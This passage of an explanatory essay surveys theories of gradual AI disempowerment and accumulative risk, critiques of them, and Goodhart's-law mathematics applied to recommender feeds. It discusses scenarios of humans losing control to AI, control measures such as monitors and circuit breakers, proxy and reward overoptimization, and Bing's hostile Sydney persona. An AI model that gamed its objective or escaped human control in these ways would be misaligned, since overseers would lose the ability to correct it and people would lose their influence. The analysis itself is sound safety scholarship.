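- Insecurity: criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can no longer tell genuine documents from synthetic ones.
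- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: democracies adopt monitoring tools once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilization: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into rival blocs.
- Rights infringement: constant data collection wears away privacy and free expression, and automated profiling treats some groups unjustly.

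The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. AI faults that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may not recover.

The manipulation part of the scenario involves recommender systems. Kasirzadeh imagines AI assistants and agents embedded in these systems that steadily pressure each user and adapt to the user's responses, with each success making the next one easier. Manipulation doesn't cause the blackouts, but it makes order much harder to restore afterward, because people have learned to distrust the news and each other.

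Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't need a superintelligence, but it does involve propagandists, cybercriminals and bioterrorists who misuse AI on purpose, and she describes the final attack as orchestrated. Her manipulative assistants are also much more capable than a feed ranker. A version with only narrow proxy optimizers would have to rely on another trigger, such as a pandemic or a financial crash. Her definition permits this because the trigger can come from any source. But feed rankers would then be one contributor among several, and it would be difficult to say how much of the damage they caused.

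Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and that societies should build the monitoring to deal with it. She leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie, and suggests testing the hypothesis with computer simulations.

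Finance offers a real case of the same pattern. In a reply to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did little harm and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system could absorb shocks only until reserves fell below a tipping point.

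Vredenburgh concludes that a technical limit on AI's abilities, which the three philosophers had counted as one way for humanity to survive, would not remove accumulative risk. The danger comes from how widely institutions use AI and how closely they are connected, and moderately capable systems can spread widely too. She also doubts that people can count on a medium-sized accident to alarm them in time, since a system of this kind may look sturdy until just before it fails. She would prefer something like the stress tests that central banks use to work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

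Another difficulty is that caution depends on how many decisions one considers together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 AI deployments independently adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A regulator judging them one at a time could reasonably approve them all, since each brings clear benefits at a tiny risk, but together they would carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, doesn't settle whether to judge deployments singly or as a set.

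### Institutions that no longer need people

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with a society that has broken down, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns of a society that keeps working, perhaps very efficiently, but no longer serves people.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states mostly give people a good deal of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. But it also happens because these institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". If AI can do the work instead, institutions lose a reason to look after people, who also lose much of their power to make institutions do so.

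People's work gives them influence over the economy because it earns them money to spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Customers can rely on many strangers to supply their coffee because those strangers get paid, usually with money the customers earned at work. If AI takes over the jobs, people will lose their wages and businesses will turn to whoever or whatever can still pay. Governments could replace the lost income, but that would require redistribution on an unprecedented scale.

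States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose rulers can give citizens less attention because they need less from them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Human police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can do. A government with an automated security force would have less reason to worry about refusals.

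Culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art, has depended on people to carry it. Harmful ideas can spread widely, but an idea that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. AI systems that create, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

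Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would keep each other in check. If automation destroyed wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would lose political power because they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to weaken the laws and attitudes that might restrain them. And if the state tried to protect people from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain more control over what they read and hear.

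The three losses are supposed to reinforce one another in this way. This part of the argument is the most open to dispute, because losing influence in one area can provoke people to defend it in another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might remain wealthy while almost all economic activity goes towards purposes that have nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or other necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues would count either outcome as an existential catastrophe if people could never regain their influence.

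### How much of this a feed ranker could do

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI that can replace most human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it may eventually do nearly any cognitive task, including the new ones displaced workers would otherwise take up.

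A feed ranker can't grow food, staff a tax office or command a police force. The platform that runs it also needs people more than most businesses do. They write the posts, their clicks train the ranker, and advertisers pay to reach them because they have money to spend. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, this dependence should keep the platform responsive to people, although it responds more to their attention than to their welfare.

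Recommender systems enter the argument in two more modest ways. Where an institution already rewards bad outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans would, and Kulveit and colleagues say that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive. Ranking algorithms have also taken over from editors much of the work of choosing what people read and watch, and human creators now adapt their work to what the algorithms promote. This gives algorithms real cultural influence, but only over selection, since people still produce most of the material and are still the audience for it.

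When Kulveit and colleagues write that the process needn't involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", they mean that no AI has to scheme for power, not that narrow systems would be enough. An AI that directs a company's investments or drafts a country's laws could still be a general agent, even if it did exactly what its employers asked. In principle, a large collection of narrow systems might replace most human work. But whenever people found a new kind of job, somebody would have to build another system to do it, which would probably make the change slower and easier to resist.

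Later work on gradual loss of control still mostly assumes that AI is generally capable. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classes the risk as unintentional and produced by many interacting agents, but the chain of events he models begins with generally capable AI that displaces human labour. In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Krook describes people handing over their decisions because AI has become smarter and their own choices lead to worse results. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone judged unable to do so, and expects people to lose skills such as critical thinking in the process.

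*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, suggests that the process could start with less capable AI. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous systems. If those teams work faster but their output reflects different values from that of people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. However, a team could also work faster and still express its members' values well.

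The main differences between the accounts are as follows:

| Account | What causes the harm | What AI must be able to do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Incentives that push even careful people towards risky choices | Nothing in particular; it only has to change the incentives | No single ending; examples run from lost privacy to nuclear war |
| Kasirzadeh | Many AI-related harms that weaken society together | A range of tasks across many systems, without superintelligence | A trigger causes a collapse with no recovery |
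| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that stop needing human work and thought | Most human work, without any wish for power | People permanently lose influence, and perhaps the means to live |

Present-day feeds could therefore fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description completely without leading to either of the catastrophes in the other two rows.

### Slow harm and permanent loss

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the work closest to the case of feeds, redefines "accumulative" risk as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI. This definition suits recommender systems well, since the feedback runs through thousands of posts, and no single post may do significant harm. Because the definition doesn't require society to collapse, the risk is easier to study, but evidence that it exists would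 not be evidence for Kasirzadeh's catastrophe.

Other writers have broadened the category. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) connects it to declining shared prosperity and impaired learning, which it argues could destabilize societies over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes mass unemployment, concentrated power and human enfeeblement in the same category. These are all serious problems, but a category this broad can include almost any slow harm, and writers still need to show how a particular harm would become irreversible.

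Gradual disempowerment is similarly hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content that humans create. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even within military AI, the idea still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

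*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the end state more precisely by treating people's effective influence over civilization as a quantity between 0 (none) and 1 (strong). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low value and the permanent loss of every realistic means of regaining influence. People can still hold formal authority in this state, for example if a parliament keeps voting for laws that only machines can understand or carry out. The measure doesn't show how influence is divided among people, so a society could score high even if a few executives held most of the influence.

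By this standard, users who have very little say over their feeds are not permanently disempowered as long as a regulator, a competitor or the platform itself can still change the ranking. The danger grows if their ability to do so also weakens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that interactions between AI systems and the rest of society can create risks even when technical safeguards have dealt with narrower harms. It describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

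## The view that companies and institutions remain in charge

Christiano, Critch and Kulveit all describe people losing control of systems that pursue numerical targets. Some social scientists and computer scientists find this odd, because people chose those targets and can change them. Firms and governments also pursued numerical targets for centuries before machine learning, and people more or less learned to live with it. Other sceptics grant that a bad proxy can do harm, but expect people to notice and push back long before the harm becomes permanent.

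### Who holds the controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a detailed case for continued human control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because organisations change slowly.

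Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people lose control only if a capable system also gains power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather withhold the power. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can call in a human when it behaves strangely. Circuit breakers can halt it at a preset limit, as they have in stock markets since the "flash crash" of 2010. Engineers can also restrict it to the data and tools its task requires.

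They don't want a human to approve every decision, because they expect that reviewers would start rubber-stamping or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor. Critch told a similar story about boards that stop reviewing their AI's decisions. But they think there are many workable options between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI in these ways.

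Firms would pay for this supervision mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be commercially worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to succeed at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones, so a machine that takes orders too literally should never gain power.

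Narayanan and Kapoor's best commercial evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these results, though the sample is only a handful of companies. They accept that markets fail when buyers can't judge safety for themselves, and that races to the bottom have been common in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. They think these races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

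Another example offered for this view supports it less well. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was little help to doctors who hadn't yet spotted the disease. People did find the fault, but only after the tool had reached patients.

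Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where they say companies have arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms, TikTok has pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations in their feeds, and regulators have been slow. One reason they give for the difference is that investigators can usually trace the harm from a car crash to a product, whereas research on what feeds do to people remains contested. Another is that societies have had over a century to work out what they expect of carmakers, who weren't considered responsible for safety in the early decades. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

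This concedes a lot about recommender systems, because it shows where the paperclip argument fails. An early test catches an over-literal system only if the testers measure something better than the proxy. The robot fails its trial because everybody can recognise a theft, but a feed that treats "interesting" as "likely to draw a reply" may pass easily. The company's A/B test measures how often users come back, and if they come back more often, the company keeps the new version.

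Narayanan and Kapoor expect large harms of this general kind, including lost trust, polluted information and concentrated power. They compare their concern with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but note that her account relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, whereas theirs is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their essay sets out a worldview rather than answering every objection, and it devotes only one sentence to this judgement.

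Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also bears on who is in charge. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting which AI systems companies may release. This requires funding from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at both. People on all sides of the AI debate support audits, transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, yet they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these, which suggests that an institution can have the power to control AI without using it.

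*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is normal because its impacts arrive gradually. Slow adoption at the start doesn't show what a technology will do later. It also isn't evidence against Christiano's or Kulveit's scenarios, which are gradual too. It does give people more time to respond, which matters a great deal if they can use it.

### Corporations as slow AI

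Charles Stross, a science fiction novelist, thinks corporations are already machines that pursue one number at people's expense. In *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross 2018), the published version of a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, he called them "very old, very slow AIs" and dated the invention of artificial intelligence to somewhere between 1553 and 1844. The later date is the year of the British Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people create a separate legal person by registering a company and paying a fee.

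Stross argues that corporations have goals and outlast the people inside them. A company can replace employees as a body replaces cells, and can remove a chief executive who does it enough damage. Companies have different stated goals, such as brewing beer or building electric cars, but they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or is bought by a larger one. AI theorists call this pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that systems with different final goals tend to seek the same means. Among companies, competition helps produce the pattern by removing firms that don't seek revenue hard enough.

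Stross's main example is the car. He doesn't think the car industry by itself maximizes one thing at all costs. But when he considers it together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, he sees the outline of a system that does, and that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He also uses the car industry as an example of successful control. Turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s, and cars had no crumple zones in the early 1970s. Companies built safer cars when the law eventually required them to.

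Stross worries that regulation can fail in two ways. In *regulatory capture*, an industry gains control of its regulator, often because the only people who understand the technology have worked in the industry. In *regulatory lag*, a rule arrives too late. He thinks the European Union's requirement that websites warn users about tracking cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it appeared in 2011, when websites had other ways of tracking people. He cites a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, that the web went through five years' worth of change every year, which would make a 15-year delay equivalent to 75 years.

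A corporation isn't a narrow proxy optimizer. Stross himself says that companies have several agendas at once, including their stated purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is running them. A company that wants more revenue can also lobby a legislature or buy a rival, which a feed ranker can't do. If companies have taken over democratic institutions, as Stross believes, many humans who plan were part of the takeover. His evidence is also thin. He reads the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election as protests against a political system shaped by corporations, but people had other reasons for voting as they did.

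The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a similar comparison without attributing desires to institutions. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, a 2023 essay in *The Economist*, they argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from an H. P. Lovecraft novel, and a popular joke about chatbots.) The economist Brad DeLong combines the two ideas in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), where he calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems that process information and coordinate millions of people.

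According to Farrell and Shalizi, these systems all simplify. A passage excerpted by DeLong in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key* gives the example of a battery maker who needs to know what lithium costs but not how anyone processes it. The price summarises much that the buyer will never learn. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a *coarse-graining*, a representation that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. Other examples are census categories and the summaries of users that platforms build to guess which post to show next.

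Coarse-grainings benefit some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain market sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every sack. Grain elevator owners, who bought and stored farmers' wheat, learned to mix grades. In an invented example, top-grade wheat must score at least 80 for quality and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for $0.90. An owner buys 1,000 bushels that score 90 and 2,000 that score 75, for $2,800 in all. The mixture scores exactly 80, so the owner sells it all as top grade for $3,000. The wheat is no better than before, and the farmers who grew the cheaper part get none of the extra $200.

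The farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a technical-looking scheme whose unfairness was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble describing what AI does to them. The elevator owners knew what they were doing, however, so the example supports both the sceptics, who say that people exploit metrics for their own ends, and the writers who fear that the victims won't be able to put things right.

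Farrell and Shalizi also argue that human choice can't disappear entirely from these systems. A ministry may have to weigh war production against civilian needs, and no calculation can settle how much of one is worth giving up for the other. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off." The weights in X's ranking formula are trade-offs of this kind. If a company lets an A/B test set them, it has in effect chosen to value whatever the test measures. People remain responsible for that choice even if nobody in the company remembers making it.

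### Does the comparison refute the worry?

The history of markets and ministries shows that people chose the algorithms' goals, so one careless version of the worry, in which algorithms picked their own goals and imposed them on everyone else, is wrong. Stross blames the reliance on attention on a decision people made in 1995, with no part played by ranking algorithms, to pay for the public web through advertising. Later platforms inherited that business model, along with a strong reason to measure attention.

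But the fact that people chose the metric doesn't show that they can still change where their society is going. In Farrell and Shalizi's account of China under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. Everyone responsible was human, and the system needed no computers. Officials had power over the farmers, but the state as a whole was acting on numbers that no longer reflected the actual harvests. More recently, Beijing has rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, which encourages them to doctor the growth figures, and their superiors respond by looking for figures that are harder to fake.

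So the comparison mostly extends the worry to institutions, though it also makes the worry more familiar. People have long lived among large, indifferent systems, and Farrell and Shalizi's 2023 essay suggested how they manage it: "We eke out freedom by setting one against another". Bureaucracies limit the market's excesses, democracy holds bureaucrats to account, and markets and bureaucracies restrain democracy. *Popular Tropes* (2023), a blog post that quotes the passage, finds this picture of an equilibrium predictable for *The Economist*. An equilibrium also requires the parties to keep pace with each other. Companies can retrain feed models quickly and cheaply, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, while legislatures work at about the same speed as always.

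The older systems also depended on people, who could leak documents or go on strike. Stross notes that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, and have automated more and more of their operations since. Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual disempowerment once that dependence ends. Feed rankers haven't ended companies' dependence on people, so for feeds alone it seems fair to say that companies are in charge, and that whether anyone controls the companies is still an open question.

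### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

A critic of Christiano's Part I, writing on LessWrong at the end of the 2010s, doubted that the proxies would go very far wrong before people noticed. The critic raised three objections and didn't claim that any was decisive.

In the late 1940s, George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to maximize or minimize a weighted sum within given limits. It made many problems solvable that had been out of reach. Dantzig tried the method on his own diet. He collected the data carefully and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced, starting with supper that night, but the result included 500 gallons of vinegar.

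Dantzig had evidently set no sensible limit on vinegar, and in a linear problem the five-hundredth gallon counts as much as the first. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and ran the program again. The new diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and used common sense to decide what to eat.

The critic thinks people usually try new tools on everything, find out where they fail, and stop using them there. For example, people used computers for arithmetic and went on caring about love, honour and justice, though someone in 1950 might have worried that people in an age of algorithms would forget these values because no machine could compute them.

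Commenters gave two answers. One was that history contains hardly any precedent for Part I, since it assumes, as Clarke also noted, that AI runs a very large share of the economy (this commenter imagined more than 90%). The commenter's picture of that world was close to the one Clarke attributes to Christiano: people live well, with love and justice intact, but have little influence over the future. (None of the half a dozen people with whom the commenter had recently discussed this reading shared it. They pictured a world that was worse to live in.)

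The other answer was that Dantzig could ignore his computer. His program only recommended a diet, and he could tell that the vinegar was a mistake, so the experiment carried almost no risk. A system that acts on the world by itself can do damage before anyone reads its output, and the mistakes of modern machine learning are harder to spot than a bathtub of vinegar. This seems right, and it applies to feeds even though they are called recommender systems, because no editor approves each user's feed before it appears. The company sees the results mostly as averages, where a problem is much harder to notice than it is in a single meal.

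Dantzig had other advantages. Any harm from the diet would have fallen on him, he could change it in a day, and no competitor was profiting from the same mistake. In Christiano's scenario, the people who run the systems profit from the proxy while others suffer much of the harm.

The critic's second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use, yet nothing like Part I seemed to be happening. If the failure is gradual, it should appear well before AI becomes generally intelligent. One commenter replied that AI still had very little economic impact, and that complaints about biased algorithms might be early evidence, since nobody can measure the fairness of a classifier. Another quoted Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, who said social media algorithms had already "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy". That is a wild exaggeration, and the commenter who quoted it had argued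 with Russell about his proposed mechanism.

These replies don't fit together very well. If Part I begins only when AI runs more than 90% of the economy, then today's social media feeds are weak evidence either way, whether they mislead users or do no harm. Anyone who counts harmful feeds as evidence for the theory must also be willing to count harmless ones against it. The excuse that AI is too small to have shown the effect also gets less convincing as AI spreads.

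The third objection was that Christiano's choice of problem looks arbitrary. Machine learning works better on goals that are easy to measure, but it also works better on tasks with huge amounts of data, and it was weak at working out causes. Economic output is easy to measure, yet a country has at most a few hundred data points for it, so one could predict that AI will improve the study of individual markets but do little for the study of whole economies. The critic suspected that someone could invent a story about how any weakness of machine learning leads to disaster.

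A commenter answered that AI would probably outgrow the other weaknesses. Self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled data, should make special datasets less important. The commenter also expected AI to learn to do what people mean, but thought this improvement was the most likely to fail. Measurement is also a separate problem from lack of data, because developers can often collect more data and tell whether it helped, but without a way to measure the goal they don't know whether the next version is better or worse. Even so, if AI systems learn to act reliably on what people mean, Christiano's contrast between what is measurable and what is valuable will matter much less.

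### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that scenarios of gradual loss leave out people fighting over the problems they notice. His August 2026 paper criticizes Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only harms that make one another worse. It describes several sources of *negative* feedback, meaning reactions that work against a change.

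One source of it is how people interpret events. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People will likewise respond to what they think AI is doing, and may act before it has done it. Predictions that AI will disempower people could therefore help prevent that outcome. In the extreme case, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development.

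People can also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the campaign by American screenwriters for rules on AI. He points out that many of the workers now threatened are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a political conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost theirs to it.

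People could also resist losing control to AI, since according to *reactance theory*, those who feel that a freedom is under threat become motivated to restore it. Countries differ in their laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles, which makes a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, though Jedlička says that they treat it only in passing and assume that an AI-enhanced security force could contain it. Their best reply may be about timing. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so resistance could change a great deal while institutions still depend on people but might change nothing twenty years later. Jedlička's historical cases all come from times when institutions depended on people.

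Kasirzadeh could answer that conflict doesn't always slow the process. Her scenario already includes riots and wars between states, which make the collapse worse. A frightened public might demand more surveillance, or elect a government that breaks the agencies that could have repaired the damage. Christiano expects a populist backlash and thinks most of it will be misdirected. Jedlička has shown that a calm slide is unlikely, but people can still lose control even if they resist strongly.

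His own examples partly support this. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also describes how the British Parliament ended the "gauge war" between rival railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. That was a political decision about a technology, as his argument requires, but he uses it to illustrate how one choice can bind everyone who comes later.

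The argument from resistance is probably strongest for job losses, which people feel immediately and can blame on someone. It is weaker for feeds, because users who keep seeing tempting posts may not feel that anyone has taken away their freedom, and those who do may struggle, like the Chicago farmers, to explain exactly what is wrong. But platforms still need their users, so a revolt by users who agreed on a complaint would put real pressure on them.

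Jedlička concedes several points against his own view. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape this one. He grants that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any serious unrest, and that some risks become visible only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and the climate.

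## When does optimizing a proxy make things worse?

Christiano's police forces and Dantzig's diet both go wrong because somebody optimizes hard for a proxy. But people routinely rely on proxies with tolerable results. For example, doctors lower their patients' blood pressure, which is a proxy for health, and few people want them to stop. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically when optimizing a proxy is harmful.

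### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have got there before Goodhart, as Manheim notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020).)

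Both sentences describe what happens to the measure, not the goal. A thermometer held over a candle no longer measures the room's temperature, but the room is no colder. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, likewise define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. They distinguish four causes, which a feed can illustrate.

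*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the proxy. If a post's score is its real worth to the user plus some error, then a ranker that picks the highest scores favors posts whose errors raised their scores, as well as good posts. Suppose worth and error vary equally, each on a bell curve around zero. A post that scores 4 then has an expected worth of only 2, which is still much better than the average post. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to handle, because one can predict the shortfall and adjust for it. For example, a ranker could lower the scores of posts that are only seconds old, since its predictions about them are less reliable.

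In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for high scores on a proxy leads to cases unlike those in which anyone checked it. Among people who watch up to an hour of video a day, those who watch longer may well be enjoying it more. Someone who watches for nine hours may be lonely, ill or unable to stop. The proxy may fail there because the engineers relied on a simplification that was good enough in the ordinary range, or because the relationship between watch time and enjoyment changes beyond some point.

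*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening on the measure. Suppose interesting posts attract replies because they give people something to say. If a platform that wants more interesting posts opens a reply box under every post, replies go up but the posts are no more interesting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against an imperfect model of human judgement, gives a similar hypothetical. If informative answers tend to be long, using such a model to select answers may produce longer answers that are no better.

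*Adversarial* Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. X's ranking algorithm currently gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who knows this can put a small deliberate mistake in every post to attract replies correcting it. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of adversarial Goodhart the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

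Only the adversarial variant requires someone to work against the platform. Regressional and extremal effects can arise even in a program that only sorts a list.

### How large the errors get

A sorted list can still be better than an unsorted one, even when the scores are inflated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when further sorting stops helping and when it starts to hurt. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. They then keep only the options with the highest M, raise the cutoff, and follow what happens to G. The answer depends mostly on how often very large errors occur. In terms of a feed, their main cases look like this:

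| Errors in the score | Average real worth of the selected posts as the cutoff rises |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, with worth also on a bell curve | Keeps rising, though more slowly than the score |
| Exponential, with a limit on how good a post can be | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law, with the same limit | Rises, then falls back to the average of all posts |
| Power law, with extreme errors most common among the worst posts | Can fall without limit |

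If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a post with a huge score almost certainly has considerable worth. If they follow a power law, huge errors are still uncommon but much less so, and a huge score is most likely the result of a huge error. As long as the errors are unrelated to a post's worth, the user ends up no worse off than with a feed in random order. For the feed to become worse than random, the system has to overrate bad posts by more extreme amounts than good ones. This could happen if, for instance, the posts that most upset people also drew the most unpredictable bursts of replies.

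*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies what happens when worth and error are related. If both follow bell curves and worth varies more than error, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades to nothing. The paper calls this the benign case. It also constructs a case in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Heavy tails are therefore a warning sign, but they don't reliably indicate how bad the damage will be.

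El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows someone 15 posts out of 1,500 candidates is picking the top 1%, and it is hard to believe that any platform's measure of what is good for its users comes close to that correlation. But the rule assumes that the errors follow a power law and that a post's worth has an upper limit. When the worth of posts also follows a power law, the harm may begin only with much stricter selection, at about one option in four million in one of their calculations. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which tails real metrics have, and how much the rule matters in practice depends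 on the result.

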